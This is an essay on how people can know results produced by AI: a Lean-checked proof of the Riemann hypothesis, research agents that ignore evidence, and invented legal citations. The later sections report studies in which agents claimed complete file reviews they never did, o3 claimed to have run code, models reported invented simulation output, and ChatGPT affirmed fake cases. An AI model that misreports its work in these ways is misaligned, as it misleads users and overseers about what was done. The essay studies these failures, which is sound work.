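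Lean treats a proof of "P → Q" as something that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So at the second line, the checker confirms that h1 takes a proof of P and that h3 is one. If the third line were "exact h2 h3", the checker would reject it, because h2 takes a proof of Q and h3 is a proof of P. Carroll's Tortoise would have asked for another premise saying that P and "P → Q" together give Q, but the checker doesn't need one because that rule is part of the program. It has other rules for definitions and for words like "every", and it applies them just as mechanically.

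A small core of Lean, called the kernel, checks each proof. Everything else in Lean, including the tools that help people and models write proofs, can contain mistakes without putting a theorem at risk, because the kernel checks what those tools produce. The result also doesn't depend on whether the proof's author understood it, guessed it or wrote it for a bad reason.

A valid proof establishes its conclusion only if its assumptions are true. Anyone can "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in two lines of Lean by declaring it an axiom and then citing the axiom. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, therefore had Lean list every axiom behind the proof's five main theorems, which are the hypothesis, a restatement of it, and three versions of a more general result. He found only Lean's three standard axioms, which most mathematicians use without thinking about it (Sutherland 2026, *Verification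 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). They say that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that one can choose a member from any nonempty collection, and that things mathematicians group together as equivalent can be treated as equal.

### Checking the checker

The kernel is also a program, so it could have a bug, and a model that had searched for weeks for something the kernel would accept might have found the bug instead of a proof. To guard against this, people ran checkers that other programmers had written separately. According to Sutherland's log for 20 November, one of these, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. Both worked from an exported file containing only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have affected them.

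If each of three checkers had a 1% chance of accepting a given false proof, and their faults were independent, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in a million. But the faults may not be independent, because a mistake in the rules could make every program that implements them go wrong in the same way. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent, which ordinary mathematics also relies on.

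Some of the runs failed at first, though no checker found a wrong step. One checker stopped before finishing five of the 175,187 files because they needed more steps than its default limit allowed. It accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it.

### Does it prove the right thing?

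A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top, but not that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A person has to read it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through all five statements, which come to about twenty lines. In words, the one for the hypothesis itself is:

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the zeros at the negative even integers.

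Leaving out the clause about negative even numbers would make the statement false, since zeta of −2 is 0. The clause about 1 is stranger, because the zeta function has no value at 1. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had to let zeta take an arbitrary value there, which their construction makes about −0.977 (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). Loeffler's first version of the statement left out the clause about 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

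Mistakes like this are easy to make, so it matters that the definition was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof. He couldn't have adjusted it to suit the proof, and experts had examined it without knowing what anyone would prove from it. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem in his files was the one in Mathlib, not an altered version under the same name.

The theorem's consequences are also evidence that the hypothesis was stated correctly. Maier reports that people combined the proof with earlier work in Lean to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians had long known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A misstated hypothesis would be unlikely to imply this inequality, in which the sum of the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 is less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,900.

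### Right answers and good proofs

Researchers long tested models' mathematics mostly by comparing their final answers with a key, because that is much easier than reading proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), by Ivo Petrov and colleagues, showed how misleading such scores could be. They gave reasoning models the six proof problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Some of the models did very well in competitions that ask only for a number, but human experts grading the proofs gave most of the models less than 5% of the marks and the best one about 25%.

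This weakness did not last. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people read and graded them. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart has about 2n such pairs. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only barely faster than n. Mathematicians wrote a companion paper to the model's proof.

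In these cases people gained the justification for the result in the usual way, by understanding the proof. A mathematician who works through the unit distance argument sees why each step follows and no longer has to rely on the model or on anyone else. Nobody has yet done this with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A readable proof can still be wrong, however. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and that readers using AI models reported problems within hours. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean, found 293 statements false as printed, and showed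 that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

Because the hypothesis is true, that step is true. If someone corrected all the other mistakes, Masullo's argument would therefore be sound. It would still give nobody a reason to believe its conclusion, because nobody could justify the crucial step without already having a proof.

### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers were arguing about proofs that people can't read long before language models existed. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by considering the smallest map that would need a fifth colour. They showed that any such map would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that a map with any of these arrangements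 could be replaced by a smaller one that also needed five colours, which is impossible if the first map was the smallest. The computation took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could check all of it by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a new kind of mathematics. He thought that a traditional proof is convincing, can be written out formally, and can be surveyed, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end. The new proof could not be surveyed. Mathematicians believed its main lemma because a machine had run a program, and they trusted the machine because of engineering and experience. Tymoczko concluded that if we accept the theorem as known, we must accept that some mathematical knowledge is partly empirical, like our knowledge of experimental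 results.

Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, a genius called Simon, proves so many important theorems that the others come to accept whatever he tells them. They begin to publish proofs in which the only justification for some steps is "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was similar, although we have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon.

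Paul Teller replied that surveyability helps people find out whether something is a proof but isn't part of what makes it one, and that people had always checked proofs in different ways. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker noted that mathematicians who calculate by hand also rely on experience, for example when they trust a colleague's arithmetic or their own. Both replies are reasonable, but someone who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes still doesn't need evidence about machines, as someone who relies on a computer proof does.

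Tyler Burge disagreed with Tymoczko in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). A belief's warrant is a priori if it doesn't depend on sense experience, and Burge thought a warrant could be a priori even when the believer relied on a computer. His argument starts from memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician uses a lemma she proved an hour ago. She relies on her memory, but "my memory is usually accurate" is not one of her premises, and we don't call the result empirical just because she had to remember something. Memory only preserves the lemma and the warrant it already had.

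Burge thought we can rely on other people in a similar way. If someone tells us something we understand, we are entitled to accept it unless we have a reason for doubt. We need our eyes or ears to receive the message, but on Burge's view they need not be part of what justifies the belief. He extended this to computers, whose output ultimately comes from the reasoning of the people who designed them. Anna-Sara Malmgren has objected that perception does more than deliver the message, because we need it to know what a particular speaker has told us.

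Tymoczko's point about surveying fits the Riemann proof better than it fitted the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken understood their strategy and knew why the computer's answers would complete the proof, so the cases were the only part they couldn't survey. People have surveyed hardly any of the Riemann proof. Reading its 17 million lines at ten seconds each would take more than sixteen years of eight-hour days. Reading also wouldn't be the best way to check it, because someone who misjudged only one lemma in 100,000 would still make about eight mistakes.

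But the 1976 computation came from a program written for that one problem, and people could only presume that a formal version of the whole proof existed until Georges Gonthier produced one in 2005. Alpöge's proof was formal from the start, and several general-purpose checkers accepted it, so readers have far less to take on faith. The story of Simon fits Claude quite well, since Claude comes up with results that others can't easily follow. But nobody has to accept a step because "Claude says", as the checkers' results don't depend on who wrote the proof.

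Burge's argument is harder to apply, because people had reasons for doubt. As Maier notes, someone announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of these proofs are wrong. In Burge's terms, that history removed the default right to accept Alpöge's word. People regained confidence by reasoning from empirical facts about particular programs, such as that nanoda finished without an error at 19:05 on 20 November. The mathematicians of November 2026 were therefore not in the position Burge describes, though somebody who came across the theorem in a textbook years from now might be.

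Burge's view also has trouble explaining where the warrant came from. Memory can preserve the warrant for a lemma only if the mathematician once had it, and a chain of testimony about a theorem normally leads back to someone who followed the proof. Here the chain leads back to a language model and some checkers. If neither can have warrant, there was none to preserve. Burge might answer that the checkers' designers supplied the warrant, since they understood why each rule is valid. That seems right about the validity of the rules, but the designers had no reason to think that this proof obeyed the rules until their programs ran.

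So Tymoczko better describes why people believed the theorem in its first weeks. They may still have known it, since both philosophers thought we can know a theorem through a computer proof and disagreed only about what kind of knowledge that is.

### Who knows the theorem?

The checkers, Claude, Alpöge and the mathematicians who trust the result all have some claim to know it, though the checkers' claim is the weakest. A checker may perform inferences in the undemanding sense used here, because it has modus ponens built in and applies it to any subject. But it has nothing much like a belief about prime numbers, and it would also accept a theorem that followed from absurd axioms. Like a thermometer, it seems to let other people know something that it doesn't know itself.

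If Claude has beliefs, it might have believed the theorem because it grasped the argument or because Lean reported that the files compiled. It probably didn't process the entire argument at once, since 17 million lines is an enormous amount of text for a language model. Mathematicians don't keep whole proofs in mind either, but they usually remember having proved the parts, whereas a model starts each new session with only its weights and whatever text the software gives it. Lean's report therefore looks like the better ground for believing that the whole proof is correct. Whether Claude's confidence, if it had any, depended on that report is a question about basing. Answering it would take experiments like the ones that revealed how Haiku added 36 and 59.

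Alpöge chose the strategy and can explain some of the main ideas, so he had more reason than a stranger to expect the proof to work. But Maier reports that Alpöge openly admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He relies on Lean, as everyone else does, for the claim that every step is correct.

Other mathematicians differ in how much they have to take on trust. Sutherland ran the checks himself and told Scientific American the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who eight days earlier had published the four questions for checking a Lean proof, was still waiting for one of the comparison programs to finish. Someone who reads only the communities' announcement depends on the honesty and competence of the people who made it, but can reduce that dependence by downloading the exported proof and running con-leche on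 a computer with about 50 GB of memory.

Those who have followed the checks have a good claim to knowledge on nearly any account of it. The method is extremely reliable, and it would not easily have led them to a false belief, because a proof with a gap would have failed the check. They can also explain why they trust the method, which should satisfy an internalist. But they can explain only why there must be a proof. The files contain a reason for each step from the axioms to the theorem, and nobody has those reasons in mind. People's justification is excellent evidence that the reasons exist, whereas a reader of Euclid has the reasons themselves.

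In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that this difference is crucial. They say proofs have a special role because they give people reasons that don't rest on testimony. In principle, a mathematician can check a proof without trusting anyone. They hold that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs in this way.

De Toffoli and Duede are right that the Riemann proof doesn't yet give anyone a reason of this kind, but it doesn't follow that people's belief in the theorem is unjustified. They say that mathematicians have to trust each other for tools from outside their own fields, and that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. If a number theorist can know a result from geometry because competent people have checked it, she can also know the Riemann hypothesis because competent people have run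 the checkers. Their stronger complaint is that the proof has brought little insight, and checking it again wouldn't change that.

### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buzzard could say this without doubting that it is true.

You can know that a theorem is true without seeing why. For example, the odd numbers, added in order, give squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A proof checker will accept an algebraic proof that this always happens, and someone who trusts the checker knows that it does. You can see why by arranging dots in a square. To enlarge a three-by-three square to four by four, you add a row of three, a column of three and one dot in the corner, which makes seven. Each larger square needs two more dots than the last one did, so the additions are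 the odd numbers. Once you see this, you could also work out what happens with cubes, which trusting the checker would not help you do.

Before the Riemann proof appeared, Terence Tao argued in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on what he calls digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing a proof. Digestion ends when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". According to McBurnett, who quotes the lecture, Tao calls this last step the most valuable. When proofs were scarce, finding one usually required a person to understand a good deal of it, so proving a result and digesting it were hard to separate. Tao expected AI to make proofs abundant.

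The separation was already visible in September 2026. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed that mathematicians were using Lean to record when they had proved a theorem before they had written it up in a form others could follow. Torres reports that on the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao ranked the Riemann proof and two other AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A human-readable proof about the equations of fluid flow came first, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last.

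Work on understanding the proof began at once. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a new version, written with Claude, that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. This version passed six checkers, and an edition meant for reading runs to 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide in the style of traditional number theory, written with the help of three AI systems. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University has produced a 73-page account, also with Claude, that marks the steps it takes on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre when Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December.

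None of these accounts yet lets a person follow the whole proof. Rubinstein's guide derives the hypothesis from a bound on a sum over powers of primes, and reduces that bound to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright. A mathematician who works through the guide can see for herself that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the thirteen assumptions, but she still has to rely on Lean for the assumptions themselves.

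She also has to be sure that the guide and the Lean code contain the same argument. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's announcement didn't match the written proof. A checker's result supports only the argument it checked. Haiku explained a sum using a sound method, but not the one it had used, and a model could just as easily write a clear, plausible account of a proof that works differently.

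People often show that they understand a proof by using its ideas elsewhere. According to McBurnett, a company called Axiom had extended the method within ten days to a broader version of the hypothesis for families of number systems, relying on three published theorems that it had not formalised. Before 2026, that would have been good evidence that somebody at Axiom understood why the original proof worked. It is weaker evidence now that AI systems can do much of the extending, and the people at Axiom may have another result that they know to be true but can't yet explain.

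## Research agents that gather evidence and ignore it

A proof checker can't answer experimental questions, such as what is in a test tube. To answer those, someone has to choose a test, look at the result and drop any hypothesis that the result contradicts. Developers now build agents, often called AI scientists, to do this work, and mostly judge them by their final answers. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how such agents reached their answers.

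### Labelling an agent's steps

The agents worked on tasks from eight domains, in more than 25,000 runs. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others, such as working out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit, require the agent to form and test hypotheses. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each model ran in two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that passes a model's requests to its tools and returns the results. In one, called ReAct, the model writes out its thoughts along with its requests. The other takes requests in a fixed format.

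The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the ReAct runs. A step could be a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement about evidence, an update of a belief, or a commitment to an answer that the evidence didn't yet support. Claude then linked the steps that depended on one another, turning each run into a graph. The researchers searched these graphs for good and bad patterns.

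One task comes from introductory chemistry: identify the positively charged ions in a solution. The agent can add reagents, heat samples, perform flame tests and look up facts, but it has only a limited amount of the solution. Suppose it knows that the solution contains either silver or lead. A good run might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Label | Link to an earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
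| 1 | The agent writes that the ion is probably silver | Hypothesis | |
| 2 | It adds hydrochloric acid | Test | Tests step 1 |
| 3 | A white solid forms | Evidence | Result of step 2 |
| 4 | It writes that this fits silver, but also lead | Judgement | Interprets step 3 |
| 5 | It adds ammonia to the solid | Test | Follows from step 4 |
| 6 | The solid doesn't dissolve | Evidence | Result of step 5, contradicts step 1 |
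| 7 | It writes that the ion is probably lead | Hypothesis | Updates step 1 |
| 8 | It heats the solid in water | Test | Tests step 7 |
| 9 | The solid dissolves | Evidence | Result of step 8, supports step 7 |

Silver chloride dissolves in ammonia and lead chloride doesn't, so step 6 counts against silver. Lead chloride dissolves in hot water, so step 9 supports lead. An agent that ignored the evidence would see that the solid didn't dissolve in ammonia and submit silver anyway. In the graph of that run, step 6 would have no link to anything after it, and there would be no update.

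In a similar case, Claude was trying to identify a molecule and proposed an isopropyl ester. A simulation of that ester produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real sample had a signal from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester on the grounds that simulations can contain errors.

### What the percentages count

| Pattern | All labelled runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
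|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence goes unused | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| The agent revises a hypothesis after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The 68% is the share of runs with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent overlooked 5% of its results at random, 64% of runs with twenty results would count (1 − 0.95^20). This may be why Claude, which solved the most tasks and tended to make the most tool calls, has the highest figure.

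The labelling rules probably raised the figure too. They counted every tool output as evidence, even a routine message about a file. They also allowed no direct link from evidence to a test, so an agent that saw the white solid and went on to the ammonia test without writing a judgement in between could appear to have ignored the solid. The instructions also told Claude to leave out any link it was unsure of. Unused evidence was more common in tasks with a known procedure (82%) than in tasks that required hypotheses (60%), as one would expect if much of it was routine output.

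Human experts reviewed the labels and links for 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of them, which is reassuring about the links Claude drew. But unused evidence shows up as a missing link, and reviewing existing links does little to show how many Claude missed. The paper also gives inconsistent rates of revision after refutation. The text of an appendix puts them at 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, but its table puts them at 41% and 21%.

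The figures for updating are also hard to interpret because the 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which the agent's first hypothesis was right or nothing refuted it. For comparison, Claude left a contradiction unresolved in 23% of its runs, and GPT-4o did so in 24%. Claude therefore revised a refuted hypothesis in more runs than it left a contradiction unresolved, though 23% is still a lot for a system that is supposed to do science.

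An agent may also change its mind without saying so, since written steps often leave out what influenced an answer. An agent that silently gave up on silver at step 6 would still submit lead. Researchers could test for this by changing only the result of the ammonia test and seeing whether the answer changed.

Ríos-García and colleagues didn't give the tasks to human scientists, so we don't know how often a chemist's notes would show the same patterns. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did compare how often models and scientists propose that an expected effect is absent. They had models generate hypotheses from puzzles in recent preprints and asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate them. Every model proposed this kind of hypothesis far less often than the scientists did.

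### What the 41.4% belongs to

In their abstract, Ríos-García and colleagues write that the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. The 41.4% actually belongs to one measured property of the models. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions about each domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning, and estimated its ability at each with a formula from educational testing:

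P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. If a is 1 and ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the chance of a correct answer is about 73%. The researchers then used these abilities, the task, the scaffold and other factors to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained. In an appendix, knowledge and reasoning together accounted for 45.2%, which is closer to what the abstract describes.

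Either way, the number measures success at the tasks, not how agents treated evidence. It also depends on what the researchers varied. If a school gave two similar textbooks to pupils of very different ability, the textbooks would explain little of the difference in their marks, but a much better textbook might still help. The two scaffolds here were both simple, and the labelled runs all came from one of them, so the results only weakly support the claim that scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning.

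A further experiment, in which the researchers started agents partway through earlier runs, supports the claim somewhat better. In a machine-learning task, one or two steps from a successful run improved the results. In the ion and molecule tasks, agents improved only when given nearly the whole successful run. When given nearly all of a failed run, they succeeded at most 12% of the time. This evidence doesn't rely on labels, and it suggests that agents find it hard to abandon a mistaken line of thought. In the ion task, though, the repeated steps may also have used up much of the sample.

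Other scaffolds make an agent record what it believes. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests, without stating a belief and updating it. The agent completed the full cycle, including belief updates, when it used a protocol that gave each hypothesis a probability and tied each change to a piece of evidence. A scaffold can therefore change this behaviour, but the protocol asks for written updates, so they are less impressive than better answers would be. *EvoSCM* (2026) gives agents a causal model that they can test and revise, and *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) also adds a record of what an agent believes. Both cite the April study as evidence of a current problem, but no one seems to have repeated its labelling on the stronger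 models released since.

### Can such a process justify a result?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process these agents use to generate results cannot justify them until developers train models on the reasoning itself. A simple reliabilist would judge the process by how often it gets things right, whatever its graph looks like. Claude succeeded in every run at building models of catalyst surfaces, so a reliabilist could call those results justified. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, similarly hold that a system's outputs can be justified without any understanding of truth if the system reliably tracks it. On the hardest version of the ion task, with fifteen or more candidate ions, Claude was right at most 28% of the time. A reliabilist would not call those results justified, so on this view the conclusion holds for only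 some tasks.

Goldman's amended reliabilism, which also requires a proper response to contrary evidence, is closer to the researchers' view. By Goldman's standard, Claude's answer of isopropyl ester would be unjustified even if it had been right.

Ignoring evidence also makes an agent's past success a less useful guide to how it will do on new problems. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In eight of them, the agents used incorrect reasoning to reach results that looked right, and the reasoning broke down when conditions changed.

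Someone else can still justify the result later. A chemist who receives the answer "lead" can heat the solid herself. If it dissolves, she has a reason to believe the answer that doesn't depend on how the agent found it. But a laboratory test is seldom as conclusive as a checked proof, and some results take months to replicate. Until someone does that work, the agent's process may be the only support for the result.

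### Choosing tests and drawing conclusions

An agent can fail at the ion task by ignoring a good test or by choosing a useless one. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) separates these two failures with a simple game. Each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. Three show red half the time, and the fourth does so 90% of the time. The player presses buttons over two to fifteen rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then has to name the biased one.

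Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If a player presses A and sees red, the chance for A becomes:

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 37.5%

A second red raises the probability that A is the right button to 52%. If the third press shows green, that probability falls to 18%, and each of the other buttons is now a better guess, at 27%. A player who still names A has ignored the evidence.

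To measure the two skills separately, the researchers calculated how often a player would have won by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence that player had collected. Suppose a near-perfect player wins 75% of games, and another wins 60% but would have won 70% by drawing the best conclusions. The second player loses ten percentage points through poor conclusions and five through poor button choices.

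Models that reasoned longer won more games, almost entirely because they drew better conclusions. Their choice of buttons improved only modestly. The best model, GPT-5 mini, won roughly 61% of games, about as often as the average human player. Some models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but the best quarter of the human players still chose buttons much better than any model.

This suggests that longer reasoning might reduce the failures that Ríos-García's group describes without making agents much better at designing experiments. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, provide more evidence that it might reduce those failures. They invented classes of proteins and experiments for telling them apart, gave models all the relevant probabilities, and compared the models' updated beliefs with those calculated from probability theory. Without reasoning, every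 model did far worse than an ideal reasoner, but several recent open models updated their beliefs almost perfectly when they used reasoning. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, identified the proteins as well as the ideal reasoner did.

These models can therefore revise a belief correctly when someone asks them to and supplies the numbers. A research agent, however, usually has to notice for itself that a result matters and judge how much it matters.

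### A guess that returns as an observation

In a harder version of the protein task, no exact calculation was possible. The models identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and some reported invented output as if they had. When Filbry and colleagues let one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, run code, it wrote a real simulation and again matched the ideal reasoner.

Responding well to evidence doesn't help if the evidence is made up. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how this can happen without anyone inventing a result. Suppose the agent with the silver or lead solution has a tool called "ion expert" that is really another language model. The agent suspects silver and asks the tool, which answers "silver". The scaffold records this answer as a tool result, alongside those of the flame test. When the agent decides what to submit,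 the guess looks like something it observed.

Romanchuk and Bondar define the warrant of a claim P as the observations that ground it and the rules that lead from them to P:

warrant(P) = ⟨observations, inference rules⟩

A step adds warrant only if it adds a new observation or a validated rule. Asking the ion expert adds neither, so the claim has no more warrant than before, even though the scaffold treats it as better supported. The paper calls this semantic laundering. It proposes dividing tools into observers, such as sensors and databases; computations, such as sorting a list; and generators, such as language models. A generator's output would never count as an observation.

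Romanchuk and Bondar also offer a theorem that circular justification is inevitable if a scaffold treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets model-written claims affect which claims it accepts. These assumptions contain most of the conclusion, so the theorem is less dramatic than it sounds. As they acknowledge, it doesn't apply to a scaffold that tracks what kind of tool produced each result.

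They go too far in claiming that a better expert model would make no difference. Testimony from a reliable source is evidence even though it isn't an observation. If the agent thinks silver and lead are equally likely, and the expert is right 80% of the time whichever ion is present, the answer "silver" should raise the agent's confidence in silver to 80%. If the expert is a copy of the agent that would have said "silver" whatever was in the solution, the agent's confidence should stay at 50%. The answer's value as evidence therefore depends on how reliable the expert is and whether it shares the agent's mistakes. The three classes of tool don't capture these factors, and even a database may contain entries that a language model wrote.

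Romanchuk and Bondar call laundering a version of the Gettier problem built into software. The comparison doesn't fit the agent very well, because Gettier's Smith has a belief that is both true and justified, while a laundered claim may be false and, by their own account, has little or no justification. An agent that guesses silver and happens to be right is more like William, who felt certain about a coin for no reason.

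It is a much better fit for someone who reads the agent's log. Suppose a chemist sees "tool result: silver" and has good reason to think that the tools in this log are instruments. If the solution does contain silver, she has a justified true belief that is right by luck, like the belief of someone who reads a stopped clock at the right moment. But if the ion expert is highly reliable, she isn't right by luck, even though she is wrong about where the answer came from.

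### Claiming work that never happened

A model can also produce false evidence by describing actions it never took. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code when it hadn't. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its actions to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that much newer models do something similar. They gave agents five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit, and checked the record of tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. They were lenient, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen one line that appeared in no other file. Here are the results for four of the twelve models, with 100 runs each:

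| Model | Opened every file | Admitted missing some | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Across all twelve, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. The researchers designed the jobs to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates on everyday work may be lower.

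These results are firmer than the ones about unused evidence, because an agent may use a test result without writing about it but can't use a file it never opened. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

When an agent delegates parts of a job to other agents, their unverified claims can end up looking verified. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims to users without checking them. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate, the agents were more likely to open every file. But when they still missed some, they failed to disclose it in at least 83% of cases.

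*AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case much like that of o3's code. GPT-5.6 Sol had to build a program for repairing software, and it reported that the final version produced the required output on both test cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. Agents also misreport work they did do. In an example from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent added four files to a folder of six and reported that there were now fourteen.

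A log of an agent's actions can expose all of these claims, but people often have only the final report. It then matters a good deal whether the report claims success or admits failure. *AgentSWE* compared agents' final reports with their logs and found nine reports that the logs contradicted, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted that it had failed or only partly finished.

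## Readers of fluent answers: what entitles them to believe?

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca. The brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, with names, dates and page numbers in the usual form. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of these decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case. It replied that it was, and that he could find it in the main legal databases. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers and remarked that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

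When the court asked for the full decisions, the lawyers handed in text that ChatGPT had also written. It was fluent enough to convince a lawyer in a hurry. Judge Castel, who read it closely, thought the Varghese decision looked in some ways like a real one, but he called its legal analysis gibberish.

*AI Hallucination Cases* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) lists a similar ruling from eight days before *Mata v. Avianca*, about a plaintiff who had no lawyer. By 23 November 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 court cases involving invented material, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks. Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline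 largely to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

The count in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* can't show how often AI tools go wrong, because it covers only court decisions about invented material. It misses fake citations that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that even legal research tools that retrieve real documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 citations of nonexistent works.

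### How much is fluency worth as evidence?

Suppose you read an argument that you can't check, and you notice that it is clear, well organised and confident. How much more likely does that make it that the argument is valid? The answer depends on how often valid arguments are fluent compared with invalid ones:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(fluent | valid) / P(fluent | invalid)

The last part is called the likelihood ratio. Say you start out 70% confident that the argument is valid, which is odds of 7 to 3. The figures in this table are made up for illustration:

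| Writer | P(fluent \| valid) | P(fluent \| invalid) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
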